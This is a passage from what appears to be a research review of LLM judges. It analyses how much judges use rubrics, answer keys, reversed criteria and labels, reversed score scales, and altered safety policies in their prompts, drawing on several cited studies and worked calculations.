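Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models. *C3AI* (2025) ran a related test, removing redundant principles from an Anthropic constitution and training one model on the full version and another on the trimmed one. Another language model preferred the trained model's responses to a baseline model's 45.5% of the time with the full constitution and 45.9% with the trimmed one. Trimming made almost no difference, but neither version improved on the baseline by this measure, since 50% is chance.

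### When the text contains the answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* used two 2026 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, to grade answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams. The grades changed measurably only when the official answer was removed along with the criteria.

The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the judges. It was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither. A lower ICC doesn't necessarily mean that the judges disagree more, because it also falls when they give every answer a similar grade. For example, suppose the true differences between answers have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the judges' errors one of 0.05. The ICC is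 then

$$\frac{0.25^2}{0.25^2+0.05^2} \approx 0.96.$$

If the judges see the answers as much more alike, so that the variance between answers shrinks to 0.05, the ICC drops to 0.50 even though the judges' errors stay the same size.

Without the official answer, the typical gap between good and bad answers shrank to 68% of its original size. By a rough calculation, that alone would lower the ICC from 0.888 to about 0.79. The ICC fell further than that, which suggests that the judges also disagreed more. They became more generous too, raising scores by an average of 7.4% of full marks.

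Without the answer key, the judges still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question, where they could work out the answer themselves. On questions they could only check against the key, the gap in grades between good and bad answers shrank to about a third of its former size. More reasoning effort also began to help, because a judge without a key has to answer the question before it can grade anyone else's answer. GPT-5.6 Luna's grades differed from those produced with the full rubric by 0.114 on average at high effort, compared with 0.143 at low effort.

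The test covered only twelve questions. Five clearly separated the answers, and three of the twelve were essays that had no official answer. No human graded anything, so the results show only how consistent the judges were. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with each other but not more with people.

### Which texts a judge can do without

A judge needs a text when the text contains information the judge can't supply itself. General knowledge doesn't include a particular labeler's preference for cats or a company's 30-day limit on refunds. Whether a judge needs an answer key depends on its ability. Judges that could solve the mathematics problem didn't need the key, but weaker ones would have. Murugadoss and colleagues found a similar difference in ability on logical correctness, where GPT-4-Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with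 human scores and Llama 3 70B's had a correlation of only 0.34.

A judge doesn't need to be given principles that it would have assumed anyway. Findeis and colleagues showed this fairly directly by having GPT-4o write its own principles for each pair of responses before choosing between them. It wrote principles such as being accurate, relevant and practical, and it reproduced 69% of the AlpacaEval labels, about as many as with the extracted constitution. Removing a rubric that asks for these qualities should therefore change GPT-4o's choices very little.

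Removing a rubric may have less effect as judges improve, even if they follow rubrics just as faithfully as before, because a stronger judge already knows more of what the rubric contains. The size of the change in labels therefore measures how much the rubric adds to a particular judge's knowledge, and only indirectly how closely the judge follows it. Similarly, a safety judge given no definition of "unsafe" falls back on its own, which may differ from the developer's.

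### Why an unchanged score does not prove that the judge ignored the text

These studies mostly report agreement with human labels, which can stay the same even when many verdicts change. GPT-4o's agreement on AlpacaEval was 72.6% without a constitution and 68.5% with one. If the constitution only turned right verdicts into wrong ones, it changed about 4% of them. But if it corrected all 27.4% that were wrong and spoiled 31.5% that were right, it changed about 59%. The true number is probably much closer to 4%, but to find it, researchers need to compare the two verdicts on each pair.

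When the principles agree with a judge's default, its verdict can't show which one it followed. Findeis and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the same AlpacaEval pairs with every label reversed, and their method extracted a new constitution from the reversed labels. Without a constitution, GPT-4o reproduced only 26.9% of those labels, as expected. With the new constitution, it reproduced 66.4%. Someone who looked only at the original labels could have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o did not benefit from a constitution.

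The content of the constitution mattered here, not just the presence of rules in the prompt. When the researchers skipped checking the proposed principles against the labels and picked from them at random, GPT-4o reproduced only 40.8% of the reversed labels.

These figures also limit the possible range of the default-following rate. If the reversed label counts as the required verdict, the conflict cases are the 73.1% of pairs where GPT-4o's default differed from that label. With the constitution, GPT-4o gave the wrong verdict on 33.6% of all pairs. If all of those errors were on conflict cases, it followed its default on 46% of them. If as many errors as possible were on the other pairs, the rate was 9%. In a larger run with 324 test pairs, GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels rose from 33.8% to 61.5%, and the same calculation gives a range of 7% to 58%. Some of these errors aren't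 failures to follow the principles, since a handful of principles can't capture every label.

The result also depended on the judge. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 24.2% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 58.9% with one that GPT-4o had written. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which used the same constitutions as GPT-4o in the main experiment, improved only from 35.9% to 39.5%, so it followed its default on between 38% and 94% of the conflict cases. On the original labels, where the constitution and the default mostly agreed, it had looked slightly better than GPT-4o at using a constitution.

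## Labels when the criterion is reversed

When Findeis and colleagues reversed the AlpacaEval labels, they also had to extract a new constitution, so a failure could come from the judge or a poor constitution. A researcher can instead reverse only the criterion in the prompt.

Reversing the criterion is the sharpest of these tests because it changes the required verdict on every item, while replacing one safety policy with another changes it only on some. The response being judged stays the same, so its length, polish and mistakes cannot explain a change in the verdict.

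### A judge that rarely changed its verdict

Bagaria and colleagues tested reversed criteria on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with responses from two small open models, Gemma and LLaMA. For each conversation, Mistral-7B rewrote a criterion so that it meant the opposite. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then judged the same response under both versions.

| Verdicts under the two versions | Gemma responses | LLaMA responses |
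|---|---|---|
| Changed, as required | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Violated" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

The judge kept its verdict on most pairs, and when it did so the verdict was almost always "violated". That could mean that it had a fixed opinion of each response, or only that it rarely passed anything. If a judge passes a share $p$ of responses under one version and a share $q$ under the other, and the two verdicts are unrelated, it will still flip on a share

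$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

of the pairs. For the Gemma responses, the judge's two pass rates were 5.1% and 13.3%, which gives 17.0%. For the LLaMA responses they were 10.1% and 28.3%, which gives 32.7%. The observed flip rates, 16.8% and 32.2%, are almost exactly these numbers.

So the judge changed its verdict about as often as it would have if its two verdicts were independent. A judge that followed the criterion would have flipped more often, and one with a firm opinion of each response would have flipped less often. A mix of these behaviors could also produce this rate, but the simplest reading is that the judge failed most responses and passed a few for reasons unrelated to the direction of the criterion.

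A judge may sometimes be correct to fail a response on both the original and the reversed criterion. Suppose a criterion is "Advises the patient to stop taking ibuprofen", and Mistral-7B reverses it to "Advises the patient to keep taking ibuprofen". A response that never mentions ibuprofen fails both. Only the plain negation, "Does not advise the patient to stop taking ibuprofen", guarantees that exactly one version is true. A reversal like Mistral-7B's in this example could have passed the researchers' manual check.

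This can't explain the whole result, because no response can satisfy both a criterion and its opposite. The judge passed 8 Gemma responses and 31 LLaMA responses on both. If the two verdicts were unrelated but had the same pass rates, about 7 and 29 responses would pass both.

In the companion test, Mistral-7B wrote one response that satisfied each criterion and one that violated it. The judge got both verdicts right in only 37.7% of pairs, got both wrong in 17.8%, passed both in 21.7% and failed both in 22.7%. It passed 59% of the responses that should have passed and 40% of those that should have failed, so about 60% of its individual verdicts were right, compared with 50% for random guessing. It also passed about half of all the responses, so it doesn't have a general habit of answering "violated". Its strictness in the other test probably depends on the Gemma and LLaMA responses, the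 reversed criteria, or both.

Bagaria and colleagues also tested whether the criterion alone could predict the verdict. They trained a classifier, built on a language model for biomedical text, on about 43,000 HealthBench criteria and the judge's verdicts, without showing it any conversation or response. Always guessing the more common verdict was right up to 89.4% of the time, so balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on passes and on failures, is more informative than plain accuracy. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model had written the responses, compared with 0.5 for always guessing the more common verdict. Criteria the judge marked as violated tended to be longer and to contain words like "not" and "fails". Classifiers also did better than chance on about 2,500 criteria from ResearchRubrics, a set of non-medical research questions.

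Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable, so this result doesn't by itself show that the judge decided before reading the response. Most responses will satisfy "Uses clear language", and few will satisfy "Asks whether the patient has a history of kidney stones", so a classifier can learn which criteria are hard. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty could explain the association, and ran the two reversal tests for that reason. A more direct control would be to train the same classifier on doctors' verdicts and see whether the judge's are easier to predict.

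### Weak judge or fixed default

A judge that gets only 60% of ordinary verdicts right may be too weak for the reversal test. Bagaria and colleagues write that model capacity is not the problem, but they used only one judge, a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2024, and they can't rule capacity out without testing a larger one. They also ran their models at a temperature of 1.0 and took one output per query, so some of the changed verdicts, right and wrong, will be noise.

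Reversed criteria often contain negations, which language models sometimes misread. Han and Kim (2026) tested current judges for this in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*. They wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations in English and Korean, phrasing each in several ways, including an affirmative and a negated sentence with the same meaning. With English criteria, the six low-cost judges gave different verdicts for sentences with the same meaning in 2.8% to 10.1% of cases. With Korean criteria, the range was 3.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) to 24.3% (GPT-5.4 nano). Claude Opus 5.5, run as a reference, never changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated English sentences, although 9.5% of its verdicts were missing.

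In one case, the Korean criterion was that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified that the counselor had summarized, but returned "violated".

These rates suggest that current judges would misread far fewer reversed criteria than Qwen2.5-7B got wrong. They don't show that current judges would pass the reversal test, since a judge that ignored the criteria would be just as consistent. The Claude judges may also have had an advantage, because Claude drafted all the materials and no person checked them.

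Reversed labels can also cause scoring errors. An early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judges react to rephrased prompts, included the question "does this response contain factual errors?" alongside templates in which "yes" was the favorable answer. The apparent flip rate was nearly identical for every judge. The researchers concluded that the flips came from the changed meaning of "yes" rather than from the judges, and they removed the template.

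A stronger design would show each judge both responses under both versions of the criterion. The four verdicts together can separate explanations that a single flip rate mixes up:

| Judge | Satisfying response, original criterion | Violating response, original criterion | Satisfying response, reversed criterion | Violating response, reversed criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the criterion | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
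| Follows a default that favors the satisfying response | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Fails nearly everything | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Reacts only to the wording of the criterion | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Bagaria and colleagues collected the verdicts in the first two columns for responses written by Mistral-7B, but they compared the two criteria on different responses, from Gemma and LLaMA. No item has all four verdicts, so their data can't show which row describes the judge. A repeat of the study would need all four verdicts on every item, plain negations that people have written or checked, several runs per item, and judges of different sizes. If a small judge and a large one both gave the verdicts in the second row, that would be good evidence for a shared default.

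### Two reasonable criteria for the same pair

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) avoids the unnatural instructions that reversing a criterion often produces. Its Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets contain over 20,000 items, which GPT-4 Turbo generated in pairs. The two items in a pair share a prompt and two responses, but each has its own context, and the two contexts call for different winners. In one pair, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favors verified nutritional and historical facts, and the other favors attention to the economic impact. Both criteria are sensible, and each response suits one of them.

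A judge that ignores the context picks the same response under both contexts and is right for exactly one, so its accuracy is 50% however good its default judgment is. When Pitis and colleagues withheld the context, every model they tested scored between 49% and 52%. When the context is provided, any accuracy above 50% must come from using it.

The pairing also fixes the share of conflict cases. If a judge has a stable default for each pair of responses, that default is wrong for exactly one of the two contexts, so half the items are conflict cases. With accuracy $a$, the default-following rate can be at most

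$$F_{\max} = \frac{1-a}{1/2} = 2(1-a),$$

which it reaches if every error is a return to the default. GPT-4 Turbo was right on 90.1% of items when the context was a short criterion, so it followed its default on at most about 20% of the conflict cases.

Pitis and colleagues also tested a second kind of context, scenarios that describe who is asking and why but leave the model to infer the criterion. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy dropped to 74.8%, which raises the upper limit to about 50%. Some of those errors will be wrong guesses about what the user needed. People didn't find the scenarios much harder. In a check of 100 items, they agreed with the dataset's labels 97% of the time when given criteria and 95% when given scenarios.

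They then ran a harsher test on Preference Bench, a set of response pairs in which one response is usually better whatever the context. They said they were looking for bad examples and told the models to give poor responses higher ratings. A model that obeyed would mostly disagree with the benchmark's labels.

| Model | Accuracy with a criterion | Accuracy with a scenario | Agreement on Preference Bench, normal | Agreement when told to reward poor responses |
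|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 85.0% | 74.5% | 88.3% | 86.5% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 79.9% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 92.5% | 81.1% | 91.6% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 85.4% | 30.9% |

Llama 3 Instruct 8B followed its default on between 85% and 98% of the conflict cases, by the same calculation as for Findeis and colleagues' reversed labels, while GPT-4 Turbo did so on between 19% and 36%. The 8B model is about the size of the judge that Bagaria and colleagues used. It can clearly read a criterion, since it was right on 85% of the pineapple-style items, but it failed when the criterion required it to favor the response it would otherwise have marked down.

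This is the best evidence in these studies that a judge's default can override a criterion it is able to apply, but it isn't conclusive. The pizza responses were probably close in quality, with each matching the wording of its own criterion, so a judge could choose correctly mostly by matching topics. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that they made the items rather easy so that the labels would be valid. The instruction to reward bad answers is also more unusual, and the small model may have lost track of it.

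Training helped with both kinds of instruction. Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B reward model on about 34,000 items, most of them from the training half of their datasets, and its accuracy with a criterion rose from 86.7% to 98.5%. When told to reward poor responses, an instruction not in those datasets, the model agreed with the Preference Bench labels 29.3% of the time, down from 50.5% before training and slightly less often than GPT-4 Turbo. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are more useful for comparing small and large models than for estimating how current judges perform.

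### Reversed examples instead of reversed rules

A developer can also convey a standard through examples. A personalized reward model reads a few pairs of responses, labeled to show which one a particular user chose, and then predicts the user's choice on a new pair. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, reversed the labels in this history and left the responses unchanged. They kept only items that the model had predicted correctly before the reversal, and only reversals after which every simulated user consistent with the new history would prefer the other response in the new pair. The prediction should therefore have changed every time, but on average it changed in 14.05% of cases.

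Wang and colleagues first checked whether the models were ignoring the history altogether. On a dataset with some users who prefer helpful responses and others who prefer honest ones, a model built on Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 97.06% training accuracy with the history and 48.44% without it. They concluded that the models use the content of the examples but not the labels, perhaps by picking up shortcuts such as which questions the user had asked before.

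The model's low test accuracy may explain the 14% figure. On new prompts, the same model was right only 53.33% of the time, barely better than chance. It had apparently memorized something about the training data, and many of its "initially correct" predictions must have been lucky guesses, which we have little reason to expect to flip when the labels do. The models were also small, at 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so the 14% figure is weak evidence about how a large prompted judge would behave.

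Wang and colleagues tried an explicit instruction to pay attention to the labels. It raised the flip rate from 6.83% to 8.98% on the dataset with two user types, but the rate fell from 20.82% to 8.17% on one with four types.

Their own method doesn't rely on the prompt. It uses each labeled pair to adjust a small set of the model's weights, moving them toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Its average flip rate was 77.81%. Their analysis of a simplified, one-layer version also helps explain why a default can survive good evidence. Let $M_0$ be the model's scoring margin between two new responses before it has seen any history, and $\Delta$ the amount that the history adds. Reversing every label changes the sign of $\Delta$, so the margin goes from

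$$M_0 + \Delta \quad \text{to} \quad M_0 - \Delta.$$

The winner changes only if $|\Delta|$ is larger than $|M_0|$. If the default margin is 0.3 in favor of A and the history adds 0.2 in the same direction, A wins by 0.5 before the reversal and by 0.1 after it. The label stays the same even though the history moved the score by exactly as much as it should have. A flip rate can't distinguish this case from one in which the model ignored the history, but the scores can.

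Reversing only some of the example labels gives a finer measure. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a test that reverses a fraction $r$ of the labels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and records the share of new pairs on which the reward model follows the reversed preference. The target is for this share to equal $r$, and the error is the average distance between the two. A model stuck on its default would have an error of 0.5. The target is debatable, because a model that sensibly followed the majority of the examples would switch all at once near $r = 0.5$ and have an error of about 0.23.

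### Reversed numbers

Kim and colleagues reversed the numbers on the scale so that 1 meant "excellent", a change that shouldn't affect the judgment. The table below gives the results for all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. Each figure is the loss of agreement, in percentage points, beyond the judge's ordinary run-to-run disagreement. MT-Bench uses ten levels and the other benchmarks five, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

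| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

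The loss is above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations. In 25 of them it exceeds the researchers' 2-point threshold and its confidence interval lies entirely above zero.

The test detects whether a judge ties particular digits to quality, so these losses don't show that judges prefer their own values to the rubric's. A judge that overrates long summaries might give one a 5 on the usual scale and a 1 on the reversed scale. The two scores match after conversion, so the table doesn't show the judge's bias toward length. A judge might lose agreement because it slips back into the convention that higher is better, or because it writes "4" more often than other numbers. A "4" means "good" on the usual scale but converts to a 2 on the reversed one.

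The slips affect only some items. On SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries, Kim and colleagues ranked the summarization systems by average score under each numbering. For every judge, the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.82 to 0.96. A judge that had missed the reversal entirely would have ranked the systems in the opposite order.

Six of the seven judges lost the most agreement on coherence or relevance and the least on factual consistency, which a judge can check against the source document. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on the numbers when a criterion has no external reference. They offer this only as a hypothesis, since GPT-5.4 lost the most agreement on consistency, and safety was among the worst-affected criteria on BiGGen-Bench despite fairly explicit rules.

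As a possible fix, they also scored each response under both numberings and averaged the results. Compared with a single ordinary run, this improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations. Averaging any two runs reduces noise, so they also compared the mixed average with two ordinary runs and with two reversed runs for the four open-weight judges. The mixed average was not clearly better than both in any of those 20 settings. With Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, it beat two ordinary runs by 2.84 points but two reversed runs by only 0.19, so most of the gain for that judge came from the reversed numbering.

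## Safety judgments when the policy in the prompt changes

Reversed criteria often produce instructions that no developer would write, but safety policies conflict for ordinary reasons. Alloula and colleagues give the example of a request about alcohol, which is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries and unremarkable elsewhere. A journalist's writing assistant has to describe violence that a general chatbot might avoid. Developers usually handle these differences by putting their own policy in the judge's prompt. But most judges have had safety training, so they probably have a firm default about what is unsafe.

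### Five policies for the same messages

Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges. Ten were general models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The other three (Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard) were models that their developers had tuned for safety classification. The judges classified items from three main datasets:

- **Multilingual prompts.** These are 779 user requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The researchers designed the safe ones to look very similar to unsafe ones.
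- **Novel prompts.** These are the 194 English requests about recent slang and events that they also used to test missing knowledge.
- **Sorry-Bench.** This is a public set of unsafe requests with model responses, from which they sampled 1,000. Here the judge decides whether the response complied.

For the first two datasets, human annotators recorded which of five safety categories each prompt mentioned (misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate). They also rated the severity as low (neutral information) or high. Under the base policy, a message is unsafe if it has high severity in any category.

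These records let the researchers work out the required verdict under any policy that depends only on category and severity. They used five conditions for the judge: no definition of "unsafe", the base policy, policy A, policy B, and a deliberately absurd policy about ball sports. The table shows how some example messages should be classified.

| Message | Base policy | Policy A | Policy B | Ball-sports policy |
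|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks where to find resources on self-harm | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Encourages self-harm | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Asks a neutral question about sex education | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Asks who won a tennis match | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

Policy A makes self-harm content always safe and sexual content always unsafe. Policy B tightens the base policy by making any mention of a category unsafe. Sorry-Bench has different annotations, so for that benchmark the researchers changed which of four types of request counted as unsafe.

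The steerability of judge $j$ is the share of the $N$ messages on which its verdict changes when policy $s'$ replaces policy $s$:

$$\text{Steer}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f_j(x_i \mid s') \neq f_j(x_i \mid s)\}.$$

Here $f_j(x_i \mid s)$ is the judge's verdict on message $x_i$ under policy $s$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 otherwise. The researchers compared this share with the number of changes the human annotations required.

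### Small changes where the policy required large ones

Removing the base policy changed accuracy by no more than 0.02 on any dataset, and accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher with the policy definition. The judges' defaults therefore seem to match the base policy well, which is unsurprising because the large AI companies have similar safety policies. A developer who tested a judge only on the base policy would learn little about whether it uses the policy.

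On the multilingual prompts, policies A and B required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but the judges changed 5% on average. Even if all of those changes were required, the judges kept their old verdict on at least two thirds of the messages that needed a new one. Accuracy under the altered policies fell by up to 0.15.

The two-thirds figure is approximate because the researchers counted the required changes from the human labels, not from each judge's own verdicts. A judge that had already called a neutral question about self-harm unsafe under the base policy would have nothing to change under policy B. Such disagreements with the human labels must have been common, since the judges' balanced accuracy on these prompts was only 67.2% even with the base policy.

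The researchers ran the judges five times per condition at a temperature of 0. They also tested three rewordings of the base prompt, which barely changed most judges' accuracy, so ordinary sensitivity to phrasing probably doesn't explain the drop.

### An absurd policy that most judges followed

Alloula and colleagues tested whether the judges were simply bad at applying unfamiliar rules. They defined any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe, then generated 240 short conversations: 100 about ball sports, 40 about other sports and 100 about unrelated subjects such as photosynthesis. Most judges classified more than 95% of them correctly. The judges also did well when the rule was changed to make only non-ball sports, or all sports, unsafe. The main exceptions were Llama Guard and Nemotron, two of the models tuned for safety.

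So most judges can apply a strange definition of "unsafe" when it doesn't conflict with their training. The harder test applied the ball-sports policy to the multilingual prompts. None of these mentions sports, and the judges' instructions stated that content unrelated to sports is always safe, so the correct verdict was always "safe", even for prompts that promote violence.

Most judges also got all of these prompts right. Tiny Aya (a small multilingual model from Cohere) and the two Claude models got 15% to 45% wrong, and Nemotron also got more than 15% wrong. Human annotators had labeled about 40% of the prompts unsafe under the base policy, so a judge with a 45% error rate flagged about as many prompts as it would have without the ball-sports policy.

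Alloula and colleagues suggest that safety-tuned judges may be more resistant to changed instructions by design. Some developers might want this, so that one odd instruction can't make a judge call incitement to violence "safe". But a developer who uses the judge to measure compliance with a particular policy still gets wrong labels, whatever the reason for the resistance.

### Calling the classes "1" and "2"

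Alloula and colleagues then removed every reference to safety and had the judges sort the same messages into "Category 1", which covered what the policy counted as unsafe, and "Category 2". The definitions of the five topics stayed the same. Under policies A and B, steerability more than doubled on the multilingual prompts, but the judges still made fewer changes than the policies required.

The researchers had predicted this from an account in which a verdict combines a prior with evidence. The prior is the judge's trained association between a kind of content and the word "unsafe", and the policy is the evidence that can revise it. In terms of odds,

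$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{message, policy})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{message, policy})} = \frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{message})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{message})} \times w,$$

where $w$ is the weight of the policy text, below 1 if the text favors "safe".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge without a policy gives a message encouraging self-harm a 98% probability of being unsafe, or odds of 49 to 1. Policy A classifies such messages as safe, and its text counts as 10-to-1 evidence for "safe", so $w = 0.1$. The odds fall to 4.9 to 1, which is still an 83% probability of "unsafe", so the verdict doesn't change. If the classes are instead named "1" and "2", the judge has no trained association between the message and either label, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The same evidence is now enough to bring the probability of the wrong class down to 9%, and the verdict follows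 the policy.

This is evidence that the judges' failures didn't come from misunderstanding the policy or the message. A judge that couldn't read the Arabic prompt, or couldn't work out what "any mention" covers, would have the same difficulty whatever the classes were called. The ball-sports result is further evidence, since most judges had no trouble applying a new definition of "unsafe" when the content was harmless. The judges seem to fail only when the word "unsafe" is combined with content that training has tied to it.

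One weakness of this comparison is that the two prompts differ in more than their labels. The safety prompt describes low and high severity for each topic and then makes high severity unsafe, so the judge has to work in two steps. The numbered prompt skips severity and gives one line for each class under each topic. Accuracy on the base policy was about the same with both prompts (67.2% and 68.1% on the multilingual prompts), but on that policy the judge's default already gives most of the right answers. A clearer layout might help only when the policy is unusual. Researchers could check this by using the numbered layout with the words "safe" and "unsafe".

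More flips also did not always mean better verdicts. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over the judges and measured against whichever policy was in the prompt.

| Items | Base, safe/unsafe | A, safe/unsafe | A, 1/2 | B, safe/unsafe | B, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | 67.2 | 57.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Multilingual prompts with responses | 72.6 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 49.4 |
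| Novel prompts | 66.4 | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Novel prompts with responses | 65.7 | 66.8 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Sorry-Bench responses | 78.2 | 80.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

Relabeling raised accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons. The clearest case is policy A on the multilingual prompts, where accuracy fell by almost 10 points with the safety labels and recovered completely with the numbers. But when the judges were given policy B for multilingual prompts with responses, relabeling lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than chance, so they weren't applying the policy. The drop from the base policy to the altered ones is also much smaller outside the first row, and for policy A it disappears in two rows. The evidence that judges resist a new policy is therefore strongest for the multilingual prompts.

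The numbers may not be completely neutral either, because Kim and colleagues found that some judges associate particular digits with quality when they score on a scale.

### Which judges changed their verdicts

GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Judges that adapted to policy A also tended to adapt to policy B, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65 across the three datasets, so steerability looks like a fairly stable property of a model. It wasn't reliably correlated with accuracy under the base policy, so a developer who chooses the most accurate judge won't necessarily get a steerable one.

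How well a judge followed the policy also didn't correlate with how much it used background information. When Alloula and colleagues added an explanation of an unfamiliar term to the prompt, Nemotron changed its verdicts more than any other judge, although it was one of the worst at following the ball-sports policy. Using background information and following a policy may depend on different priors, the first about what a message means, learned mostly in pretraining, and the second about what counts as unsafe, learned mostly in safety training.

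The researchers tested the prior about meaning a little more directly, by estimating how familiar each prompt would be from the frequency of its rarest word in a large sample of web text. Judges changed their verdicts more often on prompts with rarer words, as the account predicts. Irrelevant explanations had almost no effect on performance. No comparable measure exists for the prior about safety. The researchers inferred its strength from the judges' behavior, so the account fits the results well but hasn't been tested independently.

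### A stricter or more lenient policy

When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, four small judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts. This result seems to support the opposite conclusion, and Alloula and colleagues cite it as evidence that some judges can adapt to a simple change in a definition.

The judges in this test classified records of what an AI agent had done, such as sending an email or running a command. Most records came from the safety part of ASSEBench, a benchmark of agent behavior, where each record has two human labels, one under a strict reading of safety and one under a lenient one. The strict and lenient policies covered the same six kinds of violation. For example, sharing user data was unsafe under the strict policy unless the user had authorized that exact recipient, while under the lenient policy it was unsafe if there was clear evidence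 that the user had not authorized the recipient, or if it caused significant harm.

GPT-5.4-mini changed one verdict from safe to unsafe, and the other three judges changed none in that direction. The pattern held on 150 records from a third benchmark, where the judges changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts. It also held with a second pair of policies, where they changed 45% to 60%. A much larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed 59% of its verdicts on the original records.

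Comparing the judges' verdicts with the strict and lenient human labels shows whether the judges changed the right ones. Of the 200 records in the test, 50 have strict and lenient labels that differ, and Weng and colleagues call these ambiguous. The two labels match on the other 150, the clear records. The table converts the reported percentages into counts.

| Judge | Verdicts changed, of 200 | On clear records, of 150 | On ambiguous records, of 50 |
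|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 141 | 102 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 123 | 88 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 47 | 17 |

If the human labels are the standard, only the 50 ambiguous records needed a new verdict, but most of the verdicts the judges changed were on clear records. When a judge changes its verdict on a clear record, one of its two verdicts must contradict the human label. Claude Haiku 4.5 also kept the same verdict on 33 of the 50 ambiguous records.

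This is a harsh reading, because Weng and colleagues wrote their own strict and lenient policies, while the ASSEBench annotators followed a different protocol. A record those annotators considered clearly safe could be unsafe under the stricter policy. Still, the judges changed their verdicts on clear records nearly as often as on ambiguous ones (68% against 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 31% against 34% for Claude Haiku 4.5). That looks more like a general shift toward leniency than a careful application of two thresholds.

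A judge could produce such a shift by responding to a single line in each policy. The strict policy included an instruction to default to "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one to lean toward "safe" in borderline cases. In a separate test, Weng and colleagues weakened the wording of the base policy from "must not" to "should avoid" without naming a verdict to lean toward. For the four small judges, this changed at most 6.1% of verdicts beyond the usual noise. The comparison isn't exact, since the test started from the base policy and not the strict one, but it suggests that the instruction about doubtful cases caused much of the shift.

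This difference in design probably explains much of the disagreement with Alloula and colleagues. A judge can't follow Policy A by becoming stricter or more lenient overall, because the policy moves self-harm and sexual content in opposite directions. The judge has to set aside its default for one category and keep it for others. The results for Policy B are harder to reconcile with those of Weng and colleagues, because Policy B only makes the base policy stricter, yet the judges still changed little.

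Several other differences may matter there. Weng and colleagues compared two opposing policies, while Alloula and colleagues compared each altered policy with a base policy close to the judges' defaults. The agent records may also be less familiar than requests about self-harm or hate, which would leave the judge with a weaker default. Weng and colleagues' judges gave a short reason with each verdict, while Alloula and colleagues' prompt did not allow any explanation. Neither team varied these features separately.

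The test by Weng and colleagues shows that the policy text can change a judge's verdicts a lot. But it also had no condition without a policy, so it doesn't show whether the judge's default verdicts would be closer to the strict text or the lenient one.

### Flips caused by the wording of a policy

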